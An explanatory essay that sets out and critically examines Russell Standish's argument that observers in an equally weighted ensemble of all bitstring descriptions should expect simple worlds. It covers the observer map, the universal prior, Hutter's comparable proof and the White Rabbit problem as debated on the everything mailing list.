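# Russell Standish's Derivation of Occam's Razor from Observer Selection

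## What the derivation tries to explain and what it starts from

Occam's razor is the rule that one should prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. Russell Standish, an Australian computational scientist, has proposed an explanation of why the rule works. He assumes that every possible description of a world exists and that all of them carry equal weight. He argues that observers in such a collection should still expect to find themselves in simple worlds, and that the same starting point leads to much of the mathematics of quantum mechanics. He published the argument in "Why Occam's Razor" (2004) and expanded it in the book *Theory of Nothing* (2006).

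### The puzzle about simplicity

Suppose ten measurements lie on a straight line. Infinitely many wavier curves pass through the same ten points and fit the evidence equally well. Nearly all scientists would still predict that the eleventh measurement will fall on the line, and such predictions are usually right. A line is easier to work with, which explains why people use it but not why the eleventh point should fall on it.

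Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, object that most philosophical defences of the razor appeal to explanatory power or ease of computation, and fail to show how preferring simplicity helps anyone find the truth unless the truth is already simple. They argue instead that a scientist who follows the razor changes her mind less often on the way to the truth. That holds whether or not the world is simple, so it gives no reason to expect a simple world. Standish is looking for such a reason. *Why Ockham's Razor?*, an early version of his paper, starts from the physicist Eugene Wigner's remark about the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics. Physicists choose theories partly for their beauty, and beauty turns out to be a good guide to how the theories fare in experiments.

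Standish starts with all descriptions, each an endless string of 0s and 1s, and weights them equally. An observer reads only finitely many bits of a description before settling on what it means, so descriptions that agree on those bits mean the same thing to that observer. The fewer bits a meaning depends on, the more descriptions share it, and the greater their combined weight. An observer who reasons as a random member of the collection should therefore expect a world whose meaning takes few bits to fix, provided that such a world can contain the observer. If that is right, most of the weight among observers who have seen those ten points belongs to those who live where the line holds, so the eleventh point will probably fit the line too.

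### Worlds as structures and worlds as programs

An ensemble is a collection of possible worlds or descriptions, all of which exist. Standish borrowed two ensembles from other people.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1998), proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically. Like the mathematician David Hilbert, he takes mathematical existence to mean freedom from contradiction. The proposal is attractive because it removes the need to explain why some structures are real and others are not, such as why there should be a world where the proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron but none where it is 1,996 times as heavy. Most structures are too simple to contain observers, whom Tegmark calls "self-aware substructures". He predicts that the structure of our world is the most generic one consistent with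 what we have observed, and that our observations are the most generic ones consistent with our existence.

Tegmark acknowledges that "generic" has no meaning without a weighting of structures. He illustrates the second prediction with the dimensions of space. Three-dimensional spaces make up a vanishing share of spaces of every possible dimension, so our seeing three dimensions would refute the theory unless observers could not exist in the others. He argues that they could not exist in higher dimensions, because atoms would not be stable there. But he offers no general weighting, so nobody can say whether simple worlds are common or rare in his ensemble.

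Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, used programs where Tegmark used structures. He imagined a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible program on one universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given the right program. Each program's output is the history of a universe, with commas separating successive moments. The machine gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on, so each program gets as many steps as it needs even though some never stop.

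Running everything this way takes less information than running one universe picked at random. The program that runs them all is short, while almost every individual history is incompressible, meaning no program shorter than the history will produce it. With three symbols (0, 1 and the comma) there are $3^n$ histories of length $n$, but fewer than $3^{n-10}$ programs that are more than ten symbols shorter. So fewer than one history in 59,000 can be shortened by more than ten symbols. Schmidhuber therefore has to explain why our own history looks very regular. He does so by weighting each history by how likely a random program is to produce it, which heavily favours regular histories. His explanation depends mostly on this choice of weighting, which he introduces as the "obvious candidate".

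Standish argues that Tegmark's ensemble fits inside an ensemble of descriptions. A mathematical structure has a finite set of symbols, a countable list of axioms and rules of inference. One can encode the axioms as bits and the rules as a program that lists the theorems. This argument is reasonable for structures understood as formal systems, which is how Tegmark introduces them. It is weaker for structures in the usual mathematical sense, because one list of axioms can have many different models, and the list of theorems doesn't distinguish them. Standish leaves open whether anything exists besides the descriptions.

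### All bitstrings, equally weighted

Standish's own ensemble consists of all infinite bitstrings under the uniform measure, which weights them as if each bit were set by a fair coin toss. The strings that share a given first $n$ bits have a total weight of $2^{-n}$. For example, three tosses have eight equally likely results, so the strings that begin with 101 have a total weight of 1/8, as do those that begin with 000. The strings that begin with 10 are those that begin with 100 or 101, so their total weight is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4.

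A single infinite string has zero weight, since its weight is below $2^{-n}$ for every $n$. There are only countably many programs, so the infinite strings that programs can generate also have zero weight together. Almost every description in this ensemble is therefore patternless when taken as a whole. Since regular strings are too rare to explain simplicity, Standish has to explain it by the fact that the observer reads only a finite part of a description.

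He also claims that the complete ensemble contains no information. Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" illustrates this. The library holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page, about 80 characters to a line and 25 characters to choose from. Picking out one book takes about 6.1 million bits, so its call number would be as long as the book itself. But the one-sentence description above specifies the whole library. A reader couldn't learn anything from the full collection, because every claim in one book is contradicted in another.

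Borges's library still needs a few specifications, such as the length of a book. Infinite strings remove the need to specify a length. The information in a set of strings can be measured as minus the base-2 logarithm of the set's weight. The set of strings that begin with 101 then carries 3 bits, and the whole ensemble, which has weight 1, carries $-\log_2 1 = 0$. In Standish's words, "no bits are specified". He concludes that Everything, meaning all descriptions, is equivalent to Nothing, and that the "something" observers see is how this Nothing looks from inside.

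"Nothing" here has to mean the absence of any specification, not the empty collection, which weighs 0 and so has infinite information by the same formula. The zero-information claim also doesn't imply the uniform measure. If the coin were biased and landed on 1 nine times out of ten, the ensemble would contain the same strings and still weigh 1, so its information content by this formula would still be zero. Standish calls the uniform measure the natural one because it favours no string over any other. This appeal to symmetry is a reasonable but separate assumption, and the rest of the derivation depends on it.

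Standish acknowledges a debt to Hal Ruhl, a fellow member of the email group from which much of this work came, for the link between Everything and Nothing. *My All:Nothing model* (Ruhl, 2005) begins with a list of all possible properties and defines information as the potential to divide that list in two. The "All" contains every such piece of information and the "Nothing" contains none, but neither has any net information. Ruhl treats them as two sides of one definition, neither of which is available without the other. He noted both the overlap with Standish's book and a difference. In Ruhl's model, the Nothing does not determine whether it will last, so it repeatedly breaks down into the All in a random process that gives moments of physical reality to one state of a universe after another. Standish's ensemble does not change.

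### The tools

Schmidhuber's weighting, the universal prior, is the standard against which to judge Standish's. It requires a universal prefix machine: a universal computer that reads its program one bit at a time and on which no complete program is the beginning of another. If 10 is a program, 101 is not. The rule keeps the arithmetic sound. Feed the machine coin tosses, and the chance that it reads a particular program of length $|p|$ is $2^{-|p|}$; because no program extends another, these chances add up to at most 1. The universal prior of a string $s$ is the chance that the machine outputs $s$ and halts:

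$$P_U(s) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=s} 2^{-|p|}$$

(Schmidhuber's machine has three symbols, so his formula has 1/3 in place of 1/2.)

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, since the program only needs the number one million and an instruction to print zeros. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

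The coding theorem connects the two quantities:

$$-\log_2 P_U(s) = K(s) + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ stands for an error that stays below some fixed bound however long $s$ is. Suppose that just two programs output $s$, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Then $P_U(s) = 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32$, and minus its logarithm is about 2.7, close to the complexity of 3. One half of the theorem is immediate: the shortest program alone contributes $2^{-K(s)}$, so the prior can't be smaller than that. The hard half shows that all the longer programs together, and there may be infinitely many, raise the total by no more than a constant factor. A string that random programs often produce must therefore have a short program.

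Changing the machine also changes $P_U$ by at most a constant factor, because one can put a translator in front of every program. Schmidhuber treats this as a reason to ignore the choice of machine. Standish objects that the factor may be large enough to reverse a comparison, so that one machine makes world A far more likely than world B and another does the opposite. He concludes that the observer is the interpreter that matters, and the settled version of the argument replaces the machine with an "observer map".

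Two rules then connect the worlds' weights to what an observer should expect. The anthropic principle requires the observed world to be compatible with the observer's existence in it, which excludes incompatible worlds however large their weights. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly sampled from all observers. Standish takes this to mean that they should expect to find themselves in one of the worlds of greatest measure, subject to the anthropic principle.

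The gloss is stronger than the rule. Suppose world A has weight 0.9 and one observer, and world B has weight 0.1 and a hundred observers. If each observer counts in proportion to the weight of its world, B gets 10 parts out of 10.9, so a randomly sampled observer is in B about 92 percent of the time, even though A has nine times B's weight. Standish's version therefore requires the assumption that populations do not grow fast enough with complexity to offset the loss of measure. Since each extra bit halves the weight, populations would have to double with every bit to offset it. They may well not grow that fast, but this is an assumption about worlds and their inhabitants that doesn't follow from the uniform measure.

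### From a mailing list to a book

The programmer Wei Dai brought the two ensembles together in January 1998. In *Re: algorithmic complexity of God* (1998), a message to a list run by the futurist Extropian movement, he remarked that Tegmark and Schmidhuber had reached similar and complementary ideas without citing each other. He doubted that this list was the place to pursue them and said he would start another, which he did a few hours later with *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (1998). His suggested topics included what the set of all possible universes is, what prior one should have over the universe one is in, and why the future seems more random than the past. As a basis for discussion, he offered Tegmark's paper, Schmidhuber's, and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the Doomsday argument, which applies self-sampling to the future of humanity.

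This everything-list shaped the derivation. Standish thanks ten of its members, including Schmidhuber, and says his answer to the White Rabbit problem (why the world doesn't suddenly turn disorderly if every continuation exists) grew out of emails with Alastair Malcolm in July 1999. On 12 November of that year, Standish (1999) announced what he called his "much hyped paper" to the list in *White Rabbits and QM* and asked for criticism, before he had chosen a journal.

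The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in January 2000. A version bearing the name of the *Journal of Theoretics*, with "Ockham" in the title, has a 2001 copyright line. The final version appeared in *Foundations of Physics Letters* in 2004, and it is the best one for checking the derivation because the claims changed between versions. In 1999 Standish wrote that quantum mechanics is "the most general linear theory satisfying the anthropic principle", which assumes linearity. By 2004 he claimed to derive the linear structure itself.

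*Theory of Nothing* followed in 2006. Standish wrote it partly because the list's discussions had become technical and full of references to earlier threads, and nobody had found time to write a summary for newcomers. The book explains those discussions to general readers and relates them to the wider philosophical literature. The second of his two starting assumptions, that the reality we observe must be compatible with our existence within it, has a much larger role in the book than in the paper. He uses it to connect the laws of physics to the psychology of observers. The title plays on the risk that a theory of everything will predict nothing, because the more a theory includes, the less it predicts without extra assumptions.

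Whether Standish's theory escapes that fate depends on a chain of four steps. He must first show that equal weights on descriptions lead to a preference for simple worlds. Second, he must show that such a world stays orderly from one moment to the next, and third, that it can contain observers, since the simplest worlds are empty. Finally, he must derive the formalism of quantum mechanics from what observers do when they observe.

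## From equally likely descriptions to a preference for simple worlds

Standish gives the first step of the argument in one short section of the 2004 paper, where he treats an observer as a function from descriptions to meanings. The argument depends almost entirely on the properties of that function.

### How an observer reads a description

Standish assumes that the possible meanings can be listed, so each can be assigned a whole number. The observer map $O$ takes a description to the number of its meaning. He also requires $O$ to be computable and to finish on every input, because an observer who never finished evaluating a description would cease to exist.

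Suppose $O$ settles on a meaning as soon as it has read 101. The later bits are then what Standish calls "don't care" bits, since they could be anything without changing the meaning. All descriptions that begin with 101 fall into one equivalence class, and together they weigh 1/8. If $O$ gives the same meaning to everything that begins with 0110, the class gains another 1/16 and weighs 3/16. In general, the measure of a meaning $s$ is

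$$P_O(s) = \sum_{p\,:\,O(p)=s} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $p$ runs over the prefixes at which $O$ stops with the meaning $s$, and $|p|$ is the number of bits in the prefix. Standish then defines the complexity of a description $x$ from the measure of its class:

$$C_O(x) = -\log_2 P_O(O(x))$$

If 101 is the only prefix with its meaning, a description that begins with it has a complexity of 3 bits. Adding a second prefix with the same meaning, 0110, lowers the complexity to $-\log_2(3/16)$, or about 2.4 bits.

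In June 2005 Hal Finney went through this part of the paper line by line on Dai's everything-list, and two of Standish's answers settle how to read the formula. In the paper, $p$ seems to run over whole infinite descriptions, which would give the sum uncountably many terms. Standish admitted the mistake and agreed that $p$ should run over finite prefixes. Finney also asked what happens if $O$ gives one meaning after some prefix and another one bit later. Standish replied that this can't happen because $O$ is a prefix map, so once it has attached a meaning, no later bit changes it.

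In the final step, Standish applies his strong version of the self-sampling assumption, which favours the worlds of greatest measure. By definition, these worlds have the lowest $C_O$, so observers should expect to be in one of the simplest worlds that can contain them. Standish takes this to be the origin of physical law.

### Two observers

Two small examples show how much the conclusion depends on $O$. In the first, the observer always reads three bits and distinguishes all eight results, so every meaning has measure 1/8 and complexity 3. All the worlds are equally simple, so expecting a simple one rules out none of them.

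The second observer counts zeros until it reaches a 1, then reads as many further bits as it counted zeros.

| Zeros before the first 1 | Bits read | Number of meanings | Measure of each | Total measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

Here one meaning has half the total weight and is sixteen times as likely as any particular meaning that takes five bits, so this observer should strongly expect simplicity.

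Both observers read the same uniform ensemble, so the preference for simplicity comes from how the second one reads. Standish attributes the razor to the "resource constraints of the observer", but the first observer is more constrained, since it never reads a fourth bit. A limit on reading guarantees "don't care" bits, but it doesn't make some equivalence classes larger than others. The classes differ in size only if $O$ settles some meanings after fewer bits than others, or gives some meanings more prefixes, and Standish needs a separate reason to think that real observers do this.

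In May 2005 Paddy Leahy made a related complaint on Dai's list about ensemble theories in general. He wrote that one can get "whatever answer we like by picking the right measure". He suspected that if our universe were obviously very complex, people would be writing papers in favour of "natural" measures that give more weight to complexity. Standish has a partial defence, because the uniform measure favours no string. But the choice of $O$ still allows the freedom Leahy objected to.

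### Whose machine does the work

If $O$ is a universal prefix machine, then $P_O$ is the universal prior. Ray Solomonoff introduced the idea behind that prior in the 1960s to explain why simple hypotheses predict well. Both his construction and Standish's feed fair coin tosses to a machine. Solomonoff's machine generates the data that someone then tries to predict, whereas in Standish's version the coin tosses are the data and the machine interprets them.

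Standish's 2004 paper says that he differs from Schmidhuber in assuming a uniform measure, but Schmidhuber's 1997 paper assumes one too. Whenever Schmidhuber's machine needs another input symbol, it receives a 0, a 1 or a comma with probability 1/3 each, which is the uniform measure for three symbols. When Finney doubted the difference, Standish mistakenly answered that the 1997 paper proposes no measure over input programs. The two therefore choose inputs in the same way and differ only in the machines they use.

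Standish adds that in Schmidhuber's theory the razor follows from the limited resources of the generating computer. This doesn't fit the 1997 paper either, since its Great Programmer is not concerned about computing time and the weighting depends only on program length. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) introduced limits on time and memory, and proposes a "speed prior" that gives less weight to worlds that take long to compute.

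Standish makes the observer the interpreter, which removes the question of which computer runs the worlds but raises the question of which observer to use. In June 2005, a contributor to Dai's list objected that an account of our world shouldn't privilege one observer, and that this was hard to reconcile with Standish's insistence that the observer supplies the interpretation.

### Hutter's proof

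The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's argument is the most useful comparison, because he also starts from equal weights and states his assumptions exactly. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2010) supposes that every computable universe exists and that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program. As there are infinitely many programs, he considers those of at most $L$ bits and then lets $L$ grow. For simplicity, he assumes an observer who sees the whole universe.

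Suppose that the shortest program that reproduces everything observed so far has $l$ bits. Anyone can add unread "garbage" bits to the end of it without changing its output. There are about $2^{L-l}$ ways to do this within the limit, so at least that many programs agree with the observations. By a much harder theorem, there are not significantly more. The same count applies to any particular continuation of the observations. If the shortest program that produces both the past and that continuation has $l_n$ bits, then

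$$P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{past}) \approx 2^{-(l_n - l)}$$

For example, let $L$ be 1,010 bits. A 1,000-bit program has about 1,000 padded versions and a 1,005-bit one has about 32, so the shorter program is about 32 times as likely. Raising $L$ multiplies both counts by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. The most likely continuation is the one with the shortest program.

Padding bits play the same role in Hutter's argument as "don't care" bits do in Standish's, but Hutter makes different assumptions. He fixes a universal machine from the start, whereas Standish allows any computable $O$. Hutter's universes are all computable, while almost none of Standish's descriptions are. Hutter also samples from all universes and locations, including lifeless ones, so he doesn't need to define an observer before sampling.

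Hutter explains that if the observed data are uniformly random bits, every method of predicting the next bit does equally badly on average. His positive result depends on first passing the random bits through a universal machine. Standish's raw descriptions are also uniformly random bits, so any regularity his observers find has to come from the observer map.

### Whether "simple means probable" says anything

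Standish defines complexity as minus the logarithm of measure. It follows that a simple world is a probable one, but only because "simple" is another word for "probable" here. The claim gains content when some independent notion of simplicity agrees with $C_O$. Standish points to Kolmogorov complexity, which by the coding theorem matches $C_O$ up to a constant when $O$ is a universal prefix machine. (He writes this as $C(x) \approx K(x)$, but $x$ is an infinite description and usually has no finite program. The theorem applies to the meaning $O(x)$.)

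One half of this agreement holds for every computable observer, although Standish does not say so. A universal machine $U$ can imitate $O$ if it first reads a program for $O$, which has some length $k_O$. Each prefix that $O$ reads as $s$ then becomes a program for $s$ that is only $k_O$ bits longer. This gives $P_U(s) \ge 2^{-k_O} P_O(s)$, and with the coding theorem

$$C_O(x) \ge K(O(x)) - k_O - c$$

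where $c$ is a constant that depends only on $U$. So a meaning that needs a very long program is improbable for any computable observer. The converse can fail, since a meaning with a short program may still have a small measure. The inequality is also weak when the observer is complicated. If it takes trillions of bits to specify a human being as a map, it may place no limit on any meaning that a human could grasp.

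Standish's main defence is that complexity ought to depend on the observer. In *The importance of the observer in science* (2005), he points out that even counting the parts of a car requires someone to decide what a part is, and that an English message is gibberish to someone who knows no English. Two observers who interpret a system in the same way can agree on its complexity. If they cannot agree on an interpretation, he thinks the system's complexity has no meaning. This view is reasonable and makes $C_O$ sensible to define, but it doesn't fill the gap in the argument. Standish's *Concept and Definition of Complexity* (2008) claims that simple descriptions are much more probable than complex ones for an arbitrary classifier. The observer who always reads three bits is a counterexample, unless the claim only restates the definition.

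Standish's favourite illustration, the random string, raises a further problem. Such a string has high Kolmogorov complexity, but to a person it looks much like any other jumble of letters. Nearly all strings belong to this one class of jumbles, so the class has a measure close to 1 and a complexity, for a human, close to 0. Suppose that a person notices a pattern in a 100-bit string only when a program of fewer than 80 bits produces it. Fewer than one string in a million qualifies, so the class of jumbles has a complexity of about a millionth of a bit, though a typical string in it has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 100 bits. Standish regards this as a virtue, since it matches the everyday sense of "complex". But if we should expect the world of greatest measure, then we should expect noise, and only the anthropic principle can exclude it.

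A universal $O$ would tie $C_O$ to program length, but that may not be enough to justify the razor. Solomonoff's method predicts by averaging over every probability measure that a computer can calculate. Each measure gives every finite string a probability equal to the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit extensions. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses the uniform measure as an example, so a world of pure coin tosses is one of the hypotheses. The average converges on the true measure whenever that measure started with positive weight. Weights that favour short programs meet this condition, but so would weights that favoured long ones within any finite group of hypotheses. The guarantee of convergence comes from the assumption that the true measure is among the hypotheses. Sterkenburg, in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), puts the usual argument for the razor into this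 Bayesian form and concludes that the argument cannot justify the razor. He argues that what people call simplicity in this setting is really an assumption of effectiveness, meaning roughly that a computable process lies behind the data.

The criticism applies only partly to Standish. He claims that most observers live in simple worlds, which would be a reason to expect simplicity if his ensemble exists. This is different from claiming that a prediction method will eventually succeed. But if he relies on a universal $O$ to reach his conclusion, "simple" means "easy for a computer to produce", and the assumption that observers work like computers plays the same role in his argument as effectiveness does in Solomonoff's.

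### An observer that always finishes

If $O$ must finish on every description, it cannot be universal. If there were no limit on how many bits $O$ might read, infinitely many finite strings would leave it still reading. Infinitely many of those strings must share the same first bit, so we can choose that bit. Among the strings that begin with it, we can choose a second bit in the same way, then a third, and so on. This produces an infinite description on which $O$ never finishes, which contradicts the requirement.

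By compactness, there is therefore a largest number of bits, $N$, that $O$ ever reads, so $O$ can assign at most $2^N$ meanings. A universal prefix machine has infinitely many outputs and runs forever on some inputs, so no observer who meets Standish's requirement is universal. Even the observer who counts zeros fails the requirement, because it would never stop reading a description made only of zeros.

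Finney came close to this in 2005 when he asked on Dai's list whether every description has a point after which all its bits are "don't care" bits. If $O$ always finishes, the answer is yes. Standish replied instead that any description without such bits contributes zero measure and is harmless. But every individual description has zero measure, and a large enough set of them has positive measure. For example, a universal prefix machine reading random bits has a positive chance of never halting.

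The easiest repair is to allow such inputs but leave them out of the count, dividing every measure by the chance that $O$ finishes. This lowers every complexity by the same amount and leaves the coding theorem intact. It also fits Standish's own reason for the requirement, since if observers who never finish cease to exist, a randomly sampled observer is one who finished. But observers must then be universal computers with unlimited memory. In the same paper Standish suggests that $O$ might be a finite machine, and he later says that his argument doesn't need observers capable of universal computation.

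Standish could instead keep the requirement and use a universal machine with a time limit as the observer. When time runs out, the observer returns one fixed meaning, "unreadable". This observer always finishes and has finitely many meanings. Any other meaning has at most the measure that the universal prior gives it, so meanings without short programs stay rare. If a program of $k$ bits produces a meaning in time, that meaning has a measure of at least $2^{-k}$. These two bounds give Standish nearly everything he wants from the coding theorem, and the observer is more realistic. He would still have to argue that real observers resemble such a machine, and "unreadable" might take up most of the measure.

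Markus Müller's *Law without law* (2020) also begins with the observer, but its argument is more direct. Its single postulate is that universal induction determines the chances of what any observer sees next. Müller starts by assuming the universality that Standish needs $O$ to have.

### One simple world against many complex ones

Even if each simple world is more likely than each complex one, an observer may be more likely to be in a complex world, because there can be far more complex worlds than simple ones. This problem is separate from the earlier one about how many observers each world contains.

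An observer could read three bits and stop if they are 000, but otherwise read seven more and give each result a different meaning. The meaning of 000 would have measure 1/8, and the other 7 × 128 = 896 meanings would have measure 1/1,024 each. The simple meaning is 128 times as likely as any other, yet the observer gets one of the others seven times out of eight. Standish's advice to expect one of the worlds of greatest measure would usually be wrong here.

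Since all the measures add up to at most 1, the total for very complex meanings must eventually become small, but with a universal $O$ it shrinks so slowly that the average complexity is infinite. In 2000, Schmidhuber found a stronger version of the problem for one of the more general priors he considers, whose machines can run forever and revise their output. Under that prior, the combined probability of all histories above a given complexity does not approach zero as that complexity increases. He concluded that this prior only partially justifies Occam's razor.

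Hutter faces the problem too, and acknowledges that most of the programs he samples are close to the maximum length. His result still holds because he adds up all the programs that lead to a given observation and compares those totals. In the example of ten measurements on a straight line, suppose that a program needs 10 extra bits to make the eleventh point leave the line, and 8 more to specify which of 256 places it goes to. Each departure then has $2^{-18}$ of the weight of staying on the line, and all 256 together have $2^{-10}$, or about one part in a thousand. The eleventh point will probably stay on the line because leaving it at all takes 10 extra bits. If those bits weren't needed, the departures together would weigh as much as the line, even though each one would still be 256 times less likely.

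## Whether the world stays orderly and leaves room for observers

Hutter's argument relies on a program that produces the measurements, but no program produces Standish's descriptions. Their bits behave like independent coin tosses, so the preference for simple worlds applies only to the bits an observer has already read. An observer who has read a thousand orderly bits has no more reason to expect order in the next ten than one who has read a thousand disorderly bits.

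In *Universes* (1989), the philosopher John Leslie objected that theories in which all possible universes exist lead to a "failure of induction". In such theories, for every universe that stays lawful, many others match it up to the present but then stop being lawful. Members of the everything-list called this the White Rabbit problem, after the rabbit in *Alice in Wonderland*.

In 2005, Standish wrote on Dai's list that observers sample the descriptions repeatedly and that successive states can differ by only finitely many bits. This limit rules out very little, since even the sudden appearance of a dragon would change only finitely many bits.

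### The exchange of July 1999

Malcolm raised the problem on Dai's list at the start of July 1999. Our world could follow from simple laws, but it could also be a far more complex structure that lists every particle's position separately, perhaps from 1850 onwards, and only happens to look lawful. There seem to be many more of these "contrived" universes, where a white rabbit might occasionally run across a ceiling, so we should expect to live in one. Jacques Mallah, a graduate student, replied that such a list contains no causal relations, so it performs no computation and supports no consciousness. Standish can't use this reply, because his descriptions are also just strings of bits.

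On 14 July, in *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, Standish (1999) proposed the ensemble of infinite strings with "don't care" bits. He expected it to favour a universe with a short description that takes a long computation to unfold, and therefore with simple laws and a long evolution. Malcolm replied the same day that he had tried something similar and got stuck. He said that visible anomalies might be rare, but there could also be unseen ones, "rabbits under the floorboards" or in the Andromeda galaxy. Each universe with such anomalies would have little weight, but there might be enough of them to dominate.

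Hidden rabbits are harmless under Standish's later definitions. A rabbit that nobody notices doesn't change the meaning an observer gives to a description, so that description stays in the same equivalence class as the orderly ones.

Standish's reply the next day dealt with the visible ones. He imagined a universal machine running our universe from a program that never reads past its first $n$ bits. In a contrived universe, a bug makes the program read on into the random bits. He accepted that such a universe would be weighted as heavily as ours, but argued that its inhabitants would mostly see noise and not recognise anything as wrong. A flying rabbit would need a special pattern of around Avogadro's number of bits, so its chance of appearing is about $2^{-10^{23}}$. In the 2004 paper, Standish replaced the rabbit with a fire-breathing dragon that forms out of air, which would require specifying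 the states of some $10^{30}$ molecules.

Two days later Malcolm wrote that Standish "may just have come up with the solution". Malcolm had worried that even if only one segment of bits in $10^{100}$ contained a rabbit, an infinite string could contain any number of them. He now thought rabbits would not dominate if there were infinitely many "don't care" bits and only finitely many kinds of visible rabbit. But this condition doesn't help, because an endless random string almost certainly contains every finite pattern. It matters more that an observer reads only part of the string, since someone who reads $10^{20}$ segments has at most a $10^{-80}$ chance of finding a rabbit.

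In *WR/Induction failure problem*, Malcolm (2000) gave his own version of the defence, taken from an exchange with Leslie. Suppose our universe needs $m$ axioms, and an otherwise identical universe whose laws suddenly change needs $m+p$. In the lawful universe, the extra $p$ places can hold axioms about unrelated things, so more combinations of axioms produce it. These extra axioms work like the padding in Hutter's argument, and they make the lawful universe more numerous than any one failing universe. But the failing universes together would still be in the majority if most ways of filling those places produced a visible failure, so Malcolm also needs Standish's claim that most additions are harmless.

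### Twenty new bits

Suppose an observer reads 20 new bits, which have $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns. If order requires one particular pattern, the chance that order continues is 1 in 1,048,576. If the observer instead dismisses every pattern but one as noise, order breaks only if that one pattern appears, which has the same 1 in 1,048,576 chance.

The result therefore depends on how many patterns the observer would notice as anomalies. If a thousand patterns would count, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,049. Even if only one counts, an observer who reads 20 new bits every second will see it about once every 12 days. Anomalies must be far longer than 20 bits for people never to see them.

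Standish probably overestimates the dragon's complexity. Many arrangements of molecules would look like the same dragon, and his own measure adds them all together. A white rabbit may also have a much shorter description, although Standish argued in 1999 that nothing could compress it because no physical process had produced the rabbit. A program that computes our physics already produces ordinary rabbits, so it could copy one of them to the ceiling. Specifying a place and time in the observable universe, to the nearest centimetre and second, takes about 350 bits. Two such addresses and a copying routine might take a few thousand bits. If the observer map is a universal machine, this shorter program determines the rabbit's complexity. The chance that the copy appears near any particular person is still tiny, but vastly greater than $2^{-10^{23}}$.

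Finney made a related objection on Dai's list in December 2001. Dai had argued that a program for meaningful deviations must contain information about what observers find meaningful, which makes it much longer than a program for random ones. Finney agreed that nobody should expect dragons, but he thought some exceptions could be short to specify and still have large effects. In a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules, a single cell stuck at 1 might act like an endless source of energy. All the worlds with one such flaw could together have almost as much weight as the flawless world, and inhabitants who hadn't yet found the flaw would wrongly believe that their laws held everywhere. Standish replied that people would attribute a small violation to experimental error, but he accepted the main point. He compared the razor to the second law of thermodynamics,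 which also allows exceptions. That comparison makes the razor seem too reliable, since visible exceptions to the second law are extremely rare and Finney thought there was a "significant probability" of the kind he described.

The noise defence also has a more basic gap. It explains why observers don't see anomalies, but not why scientists' predictions come true. Suppose a physicist correctly predicts the first 20 binary digits of a measurement. Under the uniform measure, the chance of this is 1 in 1,048,576. Ignoring noise can't explain the success, because the physicist would have noticed any other result. In practice, theory and experiment agree on the strength of the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion, or roughly 40 bits.

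In Standish's message of July 1999, a program computes the world, so this kind of agreement is unsurprising. The 2004 paper drops the program and treats the bits as raw data, and nothing else in it would produce the agreement. Standish could reply that the observer map computes a whole lawful history, including future measurements, from a short prefix. That would restore the order, but it would put the laws of physics into the observer.

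### Whether evolution can supply the observer

Standish expects observers to ignore noise because evolution made them efficient classifiers. An animal has to tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock quickly, using imperfect data. He points out that artificial neural networks share this tolerance for errors, while a single wrong bit can completely change what a Turing machine does.

Evolution requires a long orderly past, so appealing to it seems to assume part of what Standish wants to explain. He can partly avoid this circularity because he needs the observer to be a noise-ignoring classifier only now. If it is, it will probably notice nothing from random new bits, so he doesn't have to assume that the future will resemble the past. He can also argue that, of all the ways to produce observers, simple laws with a long computation require the least information to specify, so most observers will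 have evolved.

However, the observer must also keep classifying in the same way. If the bits describe the observer's brain, random new bits could scramble it. Standish keeps the map $O$ fixed and outside the descriptions, which removes this danger. But evolution happened to brains inside a description, so he needs to explain why it would have shaped a map outside one.

In 2001 Dai asked how Standish explains our information-processing abilities, since an observer-relative measure doesn't determine which observers are common. Standish answered that observers sort their input into a countable number of categories, and that this is enough to resolve the White Rabbit problem. Sorting isn't enough, because an observer who distinguishes all 1,048,576 patterns of 20 bits also sorts them into categories, one for each pattern. Standish said he did not know why we have human intelligence rather than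 an ant's. Earlier that year, Mazer (2001), in *Global measure and "one structure, one vote"*, had noted the need for a single rule that determines which observers should use which measure. Without such a rule, Standish can't show that a typical observer ignores noise.

### The condition on connected components

In the 2004 paper, Standish tries to formalize robustness against errors. He requires each connected component of the set of descriptions with a given meaning to be "dense", by which he means having nonzero measure. A connected component is a largest piece that doesn't split into separate parts. In the usual topology on infinite bitstrings, two strings are close if they share a long prefix, and any two different strings can be separated at the first bit where they differ. Every connected component is therefore a single string, which has zero measure, so no observer meets the condition.

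One repair is to require that every meaningful description has a finite prefix whose extensions all have the same meaning. Every meaning then has positive measure, which Standish seems to want. But any prefix map already meets this condition, including that of the observer who always reads three bits. The condition guarantees "don't care" bits after the prefix but doesn't protect against errors within it.

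A condition that does concern errors would require that flipping a few of the bits the observer reads leaves their meaning unchanged with high probability. Majority voting meets this condition. If an observer takes the majority of 101 bits, flipping one at random changes the result only about 8 percent of the time.

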